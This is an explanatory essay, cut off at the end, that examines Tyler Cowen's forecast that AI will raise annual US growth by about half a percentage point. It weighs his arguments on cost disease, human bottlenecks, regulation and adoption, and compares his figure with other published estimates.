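# Tyler Cowen's estimate that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth

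## What Cowen predicts and where the number comes from

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, a Bloomberg columnist and a writer of the blog Marginal Revolution. Since 2023 he has forecast that artificial intelligence will add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, which would raise US growth from roughly 2% to 2.5%.

This is a very low number by the standards of the AI industry. AI insiders commonly predict growth above 10% a year, as Moll and Imas point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), and the two economists themselves think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Cowen rates the technology as highly as the insiders do, and expects it to help cure nearly everything that now kills people over something like 40 years. But he expects growth in any single year along the way to look fairly ordinary.

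### Growth, productivity and the baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and economic growth is the yearly rise in GDP, adjusted for inflation. A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two rates. If growth goes from 2% to 2.5%, it rises by half a percentage point, but the economy is growing a quarter faster. Baseline growth is the growth that would have occurred without AI. Nobody can observe it once AI is in use, and Cowen uses a round figure of 2%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for the US Congress, expects about 1.8%.

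An economy grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour, which is called labour productivity. Labour productivity rises when workers get more equipment or better training, and when firms make better use of the labour and equipment they already have. Economists try to isolate the effect of better use with total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. US TFP grew by an average of 1.0% a year over the past two decades, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026), and by 1.9% a year from 1959 to 1968, its best ten-year run since the Second World War. If Cowen's half point came entirely as TFP, it would raise TFP growth from 1.0% to 1.5% a year, which is still below the 1959–1968 average.

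### The estimate since 2023

Cowen first gave the estimate as a range, in an August 2023 Bloomberg column that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*. He expected AI to add between 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points a year to US growth, and called this "my best guess, and I do stress that word guess".

Cowen soon dropped the lower end of the range. At the Progress Conference in 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not bring explosive growth, meaning 20% a year or more. Cowen answered that it would add "something like half a percentage point a year", which over 30 to 40 years would transform the world. He also said that he saw more potential in AI than he had a year earlier. Patel published the interview in January 2025. On 3 February, Cowen (2025) set out his full case in a blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He repeated the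 half-point estimate, called it "very much a guess" and added that he had so far seen no evidence against it.

He gave the same number on 21 May 2026 at a summit that the software company Sana held at the New York Public Library. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports that Cowen forecast a rise in annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, against the 20% or 40% that some in Silicon Valley expect. In an undated Sana podcast, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he puts the boost at "0.5%, give or take". The podcast must date from around the middle of 2026, since Cowen mentions GPT-5.6 as a model about to come out. That appears to be his latest figure, though in September 2026 he was still arguing about AI and financial markets without giving a new growth number.

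So the estimate has barely moved in three years, even though AI models have improved enormously. Cowen told Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, that the limit on growth is how fast people and institutions adopt AI, not how good it is. He said he would revise the number at once if inefficient institutions such as universities and government offices rushed to build AI into their work. This position is coherent, but it means that news about what AI can do hardly counts for or against the forecast. Only evidence about adoption and output can test it.

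### What half a point adds up to

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that earlier increases have enlarged. Cowen's 2023 illustration starts from US income per head of about $80,000 and runs for 50 years. The other rows below use the same formula, $80,000 × (1 + growth rate)^years.

| Years from the start | Income per head at 2% | Income per head at 2.5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
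| 1 | $81,600 | $82,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 | $97,500 | $102,400 | 5% |
| 30 | $144,900 | $167,800 | 16% |
| 50 | $215,300 | $275,000 | 28% |

A difference of $400 in the first year is well within the economy's normal variation, so Cowen can say both that the world will be very different in a few decades and that most people will not notice much from one year to the next. If AI added a quarter of a point, the bottom of his original range, income after 50 years would be about $243,000.

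### Half a point and the public debt

Cowen claims that the extra growth would bring the US public debt under control. In 2023 he wrote only that it "could mean" the difference between an easy path and a looming fiscal crisis. By 2026 he was bolder. In Lichtenberg's account of the summit, Cowen said that with growth at 2.5% the debt, then $39 trillion, "converges to a manageable level". In the podcast he said the boost was enough to fix the country's deficit problem. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the official description of the talk, which calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

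The reasoning is based on the ratio of debt to GDP. A larger economy can carry more debt, and it also yields more tax at unchanged rates. Wolfers (2026) explains in *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?* that the government's debt, excluding what it owes itself, is about $32 trillion, or roughly 100% of GDP. When debt equals GDP, the ratio holds steady if the annual deficit, as a share of GDP, equals the growth rate of GDP in dollars, including inflation. The deficit is now about 6% of GDP. With 2% inflation, Cowen's 2.5% real growth means GDP grows by 4.5% in dollars, so the ratio would still climb by about 1.5 percentage points a year at first. At the CBO's 1.8%, it would climb by a little over two points.

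"Converges" could still be right if the deficit stayed at 6% of GDP forever. The debt ratio would then approach 6 divided by the growth rate of nominal GDP, or about 133% of GDP at 4.5% growth and about 158% at 3.8%. It would level off with or without AI, but at a lower level if growth were faster. However, the deficit is unlikely to stay at 6%, because interest on a growing debt adds to it. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget projects a deficit of 6.9% of GDP and a debt of 122% by 2036. It also calculates that each extra tenth of a point of growth would reduce the 2036 debt by 1.6% of GDP. Half a point would therefore reduce the debt by about 8% of GDP, leaving it near 114% and still rising.

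Published estimates of the growth needed to stabilise the debt are all above 2.5%. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts it at 3.3% a year, and higher if the gains go mainly to owners of capital, whose income the government taxes more lightly. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*, find that the debt ratio roughly stabilises at 3% growth. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, puts the required growth at 6%. The simple rule gives that figure for growth including inflation, and it looks too high as a requirement for real growth.

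In a separate column, Cowen made what he called a bold prediction that AI will push interest rates, after inflation, up "for a considerable period of time". If the government's borrowing cost rose by as much as growth did, much of the fiscal benefit of the faster growth he expects would disappear. Half a point of extra growth would help the Treasury a good deal, but on these figures Congress would still have to raise taxes or cut spending.

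### Why half a point

Cowen bases the size of his estimate on precedent and market prices, not on a model. In the February 2025 post he wrote that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in TFP, and that the standard growth models will not give reliable answers about such a mixture. His reasons for expecting slow gains (costly services that resist automation, human bottlenecks, slow adoption) explain why growth should stay far below 20%, but they do not by themselves explain why AI should add half a percentage point rather than some other small amount.

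The broadest precedent is the steadiness of growth. Cowen wrote that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet growth has been far from 2% in remarkably few years. He admits that he cannot explain this, and advises anyone else who cannot to distrust forecasts far from 2%. The growth economist Charles Jones, whose article Conversable Economist discusses in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but US growth did not rise above its historical average. Cowen argued similarly in his 2023 column that the rise of Korea, China and India brought a vast number of capable people into the world economy, yet US growth has lately been lower on average than it was in the 1960s.

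This is good evidence against expecting 20% growth, but it fits an addition of zero somewhat better than an addition of half a point. The historical 2% growth rate already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers. If AI follows their pattern, it will keep growth near 2% as older sources of progress run down, without raising it. Cowen's forecast therefore assumes that AI will do more for the growth rate than computers did.

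The historical record is also less smooth than Cowen suggests. In the Sana podcast he said that US growth in the decades around 1900, when electricity was spreading, was often below 1% as best anyone can tell. In his 2023 column he put British growth at about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and about 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. Patel pressed him on this, arguing that a farmer in 2000 BC could have cited bottlenecks to rule out modern growth and would have been wrong. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree it was going to take a long time. In saying so, he conceded that growth rates can change a great deal and disputed only the speed. Patel then raised China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades, and Cowen answered that it had started from an income of about $200 a head. This answer is stronger, because a poor country can copy methods that already exist elsewhere and the United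 States mostly cannot.

Cowen's estimate matches a more recent precedent. He told Hellermark that American firms gained from basic software and better inventory management from 1995 to 1998, and "productivity went up about half a percentage point". He acknowledged that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but he expects a similar gain because people's habits will limit how fast they adopt it.

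Other estimates of that boom are higher. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that the spread of broadband in the late 1990s raised US growth by about a percentage point. In the best-known growth accounting from the period, published in 2000, the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that productivity growth rose by about one point between the first and second halves of the decade. They credited information technology with about two-thirds of that increase, or about 0.7 points. Cowen's figure is defensible for a period ending in 1998, before the boom ended, but it is at the low end. The same reasoning applied to the whole of the late 1990s would have given him between 0.7 and 1 point. The surge in productivity also faded in the mid-2000s, after roughly a decade, whereas Cowen expects AI's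 boost to last for 30 or 40 years.

Cowen checks his forecast against market prices. If investors expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and firms would compete for money to invest. Both would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In 2024 Cowen told Patel that real rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal". He added that the experts agreed with the markets, and named Jones. Cowen cited Jones's forecast even though he rejects the model behind it, in which growth depends mainly on the number of people. Jones has not changed his position since. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links in production.

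By late 2026 the stock-market part of the argument, that prices look startlingly normal, had weakened. Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the advice he got from such people was mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. People who expect AI to transform the world, whether they fear or welcome the result, have been making the same bets and winning some of them.

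Interest rates are harder to interpret. Long-term lenders to the US government are demanding higher rates, but Steil and Schuster link this to the volume of new debt. In a University of Chicago poll reported by the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, almost 60% of 45 economists thought AI would change inflation and the neutral interest rate (the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy) by less than 0.2 points over two years. In textbook models, an extra point of expected growth raises real rates by about one or two points. If investors expected 20% growth, rates would rise to levels no rich country has seen in peacetime. If they expected Cowen's half point, rates would rise by perhaps half a point to a point, which heavy government borrowing could cause on its own. Market prices can therefore be used to distinguish Cowen's forecast from explosive growth, but not from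 no effect or one twice as large.

### What Cowen leaves open

The forecast is hard to score because Cowen has given no start date, so a run of disappointing years could always count as the time before the boost began. His horizon is 50 years in the 2023 arithmetic, 30 to 40 years in the Patel interview and "a few decades" in the 2025 post. The total gain also depends on how quickly the boost builds up. If it arrived at full strength at once, incomes after 30 years would be 16% higher than without AI; if it built up evenly over the first 15 years, they would be about 12% higher.

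Cowen is also loose about which measure he means. He usually speaks of economic growth, which suggests total GDP, but his worked example uses income per head and his 1990s comparison uses productivity. Total GDP grows faster than GDP per head when the population is growing, and productivity rises by more than GDP if AI leads people to work fewer hours. Cowen thinks some of this is already happening. An employee who uses an AI model to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours may take the rest of the afternoon off, and no statistic records the gain. He makes a similar point about medicine. A cure for pancreatic cancer would be a new good whose price had fallen "from infinity to some finite sum", and there is no obvious way to turn that into a growth rate. The half point therefore seems to be a forecast of measured growth, with the true benefit somewhat larger. The size of that gap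 could matter. *AI in gdp* (2026), posted on Marginal Revolution in May 2026, gives an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that US production of AI services, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and national accounts were not built to track this kind of activity.

Building data centres counts towards GDP in the year of construction, whether or not anyone later becomes more productive by using them. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute calculated that AI investment contributed about 0.4 percentage points to US growth in the first half of 2025, though he warned that some of that investment replaced other spending on information technology. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. If construction is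 included, Cowen's forecast had nearly come true within months of his February 2025 post, but otherwise it had hardly begun to. He has not said whether he includes construction, but his comparison with the 1990s is about what firms gained from using software, which favours leaving it out.

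## Why he expects slow gains: cost disease, bottlenecks, regulation and adoption

Cowen argues that much of the economy will barely use AI, that people will slow down the work they do with it, that regulators will still have to approve the results, and that organisations will take decades to adapt. Cost disease, the argument he usually puts first, supports his estimate the least.

### Cost disease

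Playing a Haydn string quartet takes four musicians about half an hour, just as it did in the 1790s. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen used cases like this to explain why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. Factory workers produce more each year, and their wages rise. Musicians produce no more than before, but orchestras have to raise their pay too or lose them to other jobs. So concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying what sectors with slow productivity growth produce, those sectors take a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate of its slowest sectors.

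Sectors that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheaper. According to *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, farming fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because productivity rose and food became cheap.

Cowen told Patel that government consumption is about 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that nonprofits bring the total to half. In the Sana podcast he put the total at 40 to 50%. He acknowledges that these are guesses. The categories also overlap, because government consumption includes the pay of public-school teachers and many of the largest nonprofits are hospitals and universities, so the true share is probably nearer 40%. Cowen expects these institutions to use AI poorly, and thinks better ones will take around 30 years to replace them.

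If half of all spending goes to sectors that gain nothing from AI, the other half must grow one percentage point faster than it otherwise would to raise total growth by half a point. If it grows ten points faster, total growth rises by five points at first, but the boost shrinks as its products become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending.

| Extra growth in the fast sectors | Boost to total growth when they are 50% of spending | Boost when they are 20% of spending |
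|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 2.5 points | 1.25 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |

This shrinking takes a long time. Its speed depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how far buyers switch to whatever gets cheaper. If they do not switch at all, ten points of extra growth would reduce the fast sectors' share from 50% to 20% in about 15 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would take about 30 years. The boost would fall to half a point once the share reached 5%, which would take more than 30 years without any switching and more than 60 with an elasticity of 0.5.

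So cost disease can explain why very fast growth would fade, but not why AI would add only half a point over the next few decades. To reach that estimate, Cowen also has to assume that AI speeds up the fast half of the economy by only about one point. He has said little to defend this assumption directly. When Hellermark asked about the parts of the economy without bottlenecks, Cowen said there were few of them and the revolution in coding had already arrived. He called it "an open question" how much everyone else could gain from better coding.

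Patel objected that cost disease raises a barber's pay only because workers are scarce, and AI could give every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. If production needs five inputs and intelligence becomes plentiful, the other four limit output more, and additional intelligence is worth less. In a July 2025 comment to The Economist, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he listed energy, data, regulation, "human stupidity" and sluggish institutions as possible scarce inputs.

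Patel is right about Baumol's mechanism, because rising wages elsewhere would not push up costs in a business that machines could staff. But Cowen's reply applies to work that chatbots cannot do, such as cutting hair. It also shifts the argument from cost disease to how much the other inputs limit output when only one grows, which Cowen has not tried to measure.

### Human bottlenecks and the O-ring model

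A bottleneck is an input or step that stays scarce and so limits output when other inputs become plentiful. Cowen gives the example of clean water, which much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks even though many people know how to supply it. He thinks rich countries face similar bottlenecks more often than people there realise.

Cowen uses Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model to explain why human bottlenecks matter so much. In the model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the quality of each step multiplies the value of all the others. If a process has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, the whole process works about 35% of the time. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, the success rate rises to 90%, and no further improvement in AI can raise it because a person still does the tenth. But output has by then grown to more than two and a half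 times its old level, so the model better supports the claim that gains will level off than the claim that they will be small.

Cowen uses a stricter version, in which the worst performer sets the level for everyone. In basketball, he writes, opponents can keep attacking whichever player defends worst. He expects that people will soon be the worst performers in the settings where AI is supposed to excel, and that AI will make them better only slowly. He told his readers that they were not smart enough to notice directly how much better o5, a future OpenAI model, would be than o3, the one then arriving. He expected much of the extra intelligence to be wasted whenever the model had to work with a human.

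He adds that people with higher IQs do not earn much more, which suggests to him that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. He told Patel that very successful people have a scarce combination of traits: they are good at eight or nine things, outstanding at one, and very determined.

The evidence from wages is weaker than Cowen makes it sound. A wage measures what one person's ability is worth to an employer. It leaves out what everyone else gains from that person's ideas, and inventors usually collect only a small part of the value of their inventions. Garett Jones, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, has argued that a country's average test scores predict its income far better than an individual's scores predict that individual's pay. Some of that correlation must come from rich countries having better schools, but it suggests that wages understate what intelligence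 does for a whole economy. Comparisons among humans also can't reveal much about machines well outside the human range. Cowen anticipates this last point and answers that the O-ring model would still apply wherever the machine has to work with people.

Patel's main counterargument was that AI could supply a thousand times as many geniuses as America has now, and that they would be conscientious and work around the clock. If one in a thousand of the country's 164 million workers is a genius, it has 164,000 to share among chipmaking, finance and everything else. Cowen agreed that AI would be smart and conscientious, but did not think it would help nearly as much as Patel expected. Asked whether doubling the world's population would raise the growth rate, he said he was not sure, and pointed out that Renaissance Florence produced its art with about 60,000 people.

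Patel then asked whether the world could have today's economy with a tenth of today's population. Cowen said no, because shrinking the population can destroy an economy even though increasing it does not bring proportionate gains. This is the least convincing of his replies, because Patel was asking whether a smaller world could have become this rich, not what would happen if the present one shrank.

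Cowen's extra half a point of growth a year would make output 16% larger after 30 years. In a textbook economy where labour earns 60% of income, producing that much more with the existing equipment would take 28% more workers, or 16% more if investment kept pace. For the United States, that is roughly 26 to 45 million extra workers, and the higher figure is about the number of people who work in Germany. Patel is thinking of billions of AI workers. Cowen doesn't dispute that there may be a billion, so he must think that nearly all of them will add almost nothing to output for decades.

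The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Cowen's number makes sense only if AI stops improving well short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Cowen rejects this reading and writes that none of his views rest on pessimism about AI models. They disagree instead about whether AI much smarter than people would still have to work through people.

The O-ring model can also be used to argue against Cowen, because if people are the weak link, firms have a strong reason to remove them. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #102*, mentions findings that doctors who use AI can do worse than AI alone when they do not defer to it enough. He also discusses an essay by Patel about a firm with no human staff, which could copy its best workers, or whole teams, without hiring or training anyone. Mowshowitz expects such firms to gain a lot by taking people out of their decisions. He thinks AI will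 soon do some jobs so much better that employers would use it even if they had to keep paying the workers it replaced.

Hellermark put a similar objection to Cowen in the Sana podcast, using call centres as his example. Cowen agreed that they would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy and progress would be slow, sector by sector. He thinks some sectors will have only AI in the loop, but most of the economy will not for the next 20 or 30 years. Firms will still need people to do physical work, persuade customers, deal with politicians and accept legal liability.

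That list is reasonable, but it leaves out most office work. Hellermark asked why a company would still need everyone in the back office if it needed people mainly to represent it. Cowen said they would move to other work, such as installing solar panels, caring for the elderly and running experiments. This may well be true, but it is an answer about employment, not growth. If AI does the back-office work and the staff produce something else, total output rises, and it rises faster if they move quickly.

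Bottlenecks also attract people who want to remove them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes this point about growth models in which new ideas help all tasks equally. In practice, inventors would gain most from improving the tasks that hold production back. This incentive should work well where the obstacle is technical, such as a lack of capable robots, but it will do less where the law requires a human signature.

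### Drugs, trials and approvals

If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to test each drug on patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still have to approve it. Until the FDA improves, Cowen writes, the number of new medicines will depend on the rate of approval, not the rate of discovery. Patel suggested that AI would write the best reports the FDA had ever seen. Better reports would save some time, but they would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

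Even with a fixed number of trials, more ideas would help. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped companies choose better candidates and only eight in ten failed, twice as many would succeed without any FDA reform. Companies could also test only the most valuable ideas, so that each approved drug did more good.

Cowen told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years would now come in 10, and that if everything sped up like this, the gain would be immense over time. The effect on growth depends on how researchers use the time saved. If every invention arrived ten years early but researchers started new ones no more often than before, the economy would make 50 years of progress in the next 40. With baseline growth of 2%, growth would then average about 2.5% a year, which matches Cowen's forecast, though he does not derive it this way. If researchers instead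 used the time to start their next project sooner, progress would run at twice its old speed and growth would be closer to 4%. Cowen's example is therefore compatible with a boost four times as large as the one he predicts.

Besides the FDA, Cowen cites the need for experiments and the supply of energy as constraints. In the Sana podcast he said he was far from convinced that simulation could replace experiments in most sciences within 20 or 30 years, and that testing AI's ideas would employ millions of people. He told Patel that new nuclear power could take ten years or more and would supply only a small fraction of the energy that a much faster expansion of AI would need.

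Medicine also matters more to Cowen's forecast than its present size suggests. He expects AI's greatest advances, after those in software, to come in the biosciences, and he thinks that what people now call health care could grow to 30 or 40% of GDP. Some of AI's most valuable uses would then be in the sector where regulation and caution delay results most.

### Adoption

Cowen writes that diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, is usually slower than even sophisticated observers expect. He says electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread.

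The electrification of factories shows why gains from a new technology can be slow. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress (2024) explains that a steam-powered plant had one large engine turning a central shaft, with the machines lined up along it. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor did not give owners the full benefit of electricity. To get that, they had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the factory around the flow of materials. Electric motors did not transform factory production until about fifty years after their invention.

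Crawford also describes the steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 and which took about a century to reach ships and railways. This is a worse precedent for Cowen because the delay came largely from the technology itself. Early engines were heavy, inefficient and unable to turn a wheel smoothly, whereas Cowen says that the quality of AI is not what holds it back. Crawford agrees with Cowen, against Patel, that the transition will be slow, and guesses that it will take decades. Unlike Cowen, he considers sustained double-digit growth possible in the end.

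Cowen accepts that AI will spread faster than electricity did. This matters for his estimate because the same total gain produces faster annual growth when it arrives sooner. If the 16% gain took 15 years instead of 30, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth.

Cowen thinks AI adoption is slow mostly because reorganising work is difficult. He told Sana that Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring teams to teach businesses how to use AI, and that in most sectors nobody yet knew how. An employer who tells a 40-year-old to relearn an entire job will meet the same resistance as one who tries to cut wages. In many cases startups will have to displace existing organisations, which can take a generation. Cowen thinks India may find this easier than the United States because it has fewer large established firms.

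Startups could plausibly spread AI in law or insurance, but not in much of the 40 to 50% of the economy that worries Cowen. No startup can replace a tax office, and a new university or hospital needs accreditation or licences before it can compete. This strengthens his case that gains will be slow there. Elsewhere, a firm that adopts AI well can take customers from one that doesn't, so adoption may take less than a generation.

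Cowen also expects resistance from workers and voters. He told Patel that many people will see the benefits of AI and still not want the world it creates, and that this will lead to "a massive fight" whose outcome he could not predict. Mowshowitz had expected the same, but observed in February 2025 that resistance "keeps largely not happening". Doctors and lawyers had resisted much less than he had anticipated, and programmers, the first profession that AI seriously changed, had resisted essentially not at all. He thought opposition would become more organised as AI took over more jobs, so he and Cowen differ mainly about whether it will succeed.

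### Whether better AI should change the estimate

Cowen's claim that adoption matters more than quality holds only where a person has to stay in the process. A model that gives a lawyer slightly better answers may change little, but an agent that can do the whole job removes the bottleneck his forecast depends on. By his own reasoning, such an agent should raise the estimate.

Cowen has said he would change his mind if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI, but this condition is difficult to apply. He hasn't said how many institutions would have to adopt it, how quickly, or what would count as adoption. A university that buys every student a subscription and changes nothing else has adopted AI in one sense, but that would surely not persuade him. On any strict reading the condition remains unmet, since Carollo and colleagues report that even most private firms use AI lightly or not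 at all.

Cowen's forecast could prove too low even if the slow sectors don't improve. In the two-sector example, total growth rises by a full point if the fast half of the economy gains two points and government offices, hospitals and universities gain nothing. Productivity in the sectors that are free to reorganise is therefore a better test of the forecast than change in the slow ones. The estimate would be too low if AI added well over a point a year there for a sustained period, and too high if it added almost nothing over a decade.

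## How other forecasters reach lower and higher numbers

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, which is 8 to 13 points above Cowen's baseline. Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon, but some comes from comparing different measures.

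### TFP, labour productivity and GDP

Many forecasters predict total factor productivity (TFP), whereas Cowen usually talks about economic growth. A gain in TFP leads to a larger gain in labour productivity because it makes investment more profitable. Suppose AI lets a firm produce 1% more with the same staff and equipment. Each machine now earns more, so the firm buys more of them until the return falls back to normal, and the extra equipment raises output per worker further. In the textbook model, the gain in output per hour is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 60–65%, output per hour rises by 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as TFP.

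If working hours stay the same, GDP grows at the same rate as labour productivity. So Cowen's half point requires only about a third of a point of extra TFP growth, once investment has caught up.

Mixing forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP) and labour productivity can create trends that aren't there. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a widely used compendium, lists the OECD's estimate as 0.25–0.6 percentage points in 2024 and 0.4–1.3 in 2025, so the top of the range appears to have doubled. But the 2024 range is for TFP and the 2025 range is for labour productivity. The OECD's 2024 range for labour productivity was 0.4–0.9, so the top rose by less than half.

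Most of the table's figures up to September 2025 come from Cunningham. Newer sources include Merali's experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Jones and Tonetti's model of automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and three scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). Where a forecaster gives only a total growth rate, the table shows that rate minus a baseline of 2%.

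| Date | Author | Horizon | Measure | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | 10 years after wide adoption | Labour productivity | 1.5 |
| Since August 2023 | Cowen | 30–40 years | GDP | 0.5 |
| April 2024 | Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP | 0.07 |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | TFP | 0.68 |
| 2024 | OECD | 10 years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| June 2025 | OECD (US and UK) | 10 years | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
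| September 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | To 2035 | GDP | 0.15 |
| December 2025 | Merali | 10 years | TFP | 1.8 |
| January 2026 | Jones and Tonetti | 20 years / 40 years | Output per person | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | Not given | GDP | 8–13 |
| September 2026 | Moll and Imas | 10–15 years | GDP | 2–3 |
| September 2026 | Korinek and colleagues | The year to January 2030 | GDP | 0.4 / 3.4 / 13.4 |

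The figures from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. Goldman Sachs made its forecast within months of ChatGPT's release, and Korinek and colleagues now treat gains of that size as the middle of their three scenarios. The OECD still uses its 2025 estimates. In a 2026 report that Conversable Economist summarises, it expects AI to add 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and becomes more capable.

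### The task-based method

Most of the lower forecasts come from one formula. Economists estimate the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do or help with (exposure), then multiply it by the share of those tasks that firms will profitably automate and by the cost saving on each task. The result is a total gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which they spread over ten years. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that activity's share of output.

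If the saving applies only to wages, the formula needs a fourth factor, labour's share of costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the values Acemoglu used with those of the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
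| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The results differ by a factor of ten, although none of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high because the early experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks. He suggests a gain below 0.53%.

His 23% looks too low for today's AI. It comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system before it could automate anything. Firms can now rent a general-purpose model for very little. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept the 23% in its 2025 estimate, which partly explains why its result is also low.

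Suppose AI could help with 30% of tasks, firms automate a fifth of those, and each automated task costs 30% less, the saving the OECD assumes. The gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 points a year. To reach Cowen's half a point a year with the other values unchanged, firms would have to automate about 55% of the tasks AI could help with. If half a point of GDP growth needs only a third of a point of TFP growth, 37% would be enough. But if the 30% saving applies only to wages, and wages are 57% of costs, the required share rises to 65%.

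That level of adoption is high given that Cowen expects adoption to be slow. The formula also gives a one-off gain, whereas Cowen expects the boost to last for decades and make output 16% larger after 30 years. With 30% of tasks exposed and a 30% saving, even full automation would raise TFP by only 9% and output by about 14% after the extra investment. His forecast therefore requires AI to do a wider range of tasks, save more on each one, or lead to new products and scientific advances that the formula leaves out. Cowen expects at least the last of these, mainly in medicine, and this is the clearest difference between him and Acemoglu.

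Merali put newer evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain about 30 times as large. In Merali's experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did work tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Some worked unaided, and the others each used one of 13 AI models. AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, because people finished sooner, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, which would make a worker with AI 175% more productive than one without. The formula then gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20% over a decade.

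Merali's estimate is too high for two reasons. It assumes that firms will automate every exposed task, because running AI costs so little compared with a professional's wage. If they automate only 23% of those tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain falls to 4.6% over the decade, a little under half a point a year. Merali also treats a 175% rise in productivity as if it were a cost saving. Getting 2.75 times as much done in an hour reduces the labour cost of each task by 64%. With that figure, the gain is about 7% over the decade even if firms automate every exposed task.

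The experiment's results on quality are more useful for judging Cowen's argument. On the analytical tasks, expert graders gave the strongest models working alone more than 6 out of 7, but gave people using those models only about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker models. Users of the best models often made the drafts worse. Cowen had predicted that people would waste much of the extra intelligence in this way, but the result also strengthens Mowshowitz's reply that firms will gain by taking people out of the process. Merali gave participants only a chat window, so the experiment can't show how much agents that do whole jobs would add.

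### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, whom Cowen cites in his support, builds on the O-ring model. When a share s of tasks becomes free, output rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one because tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

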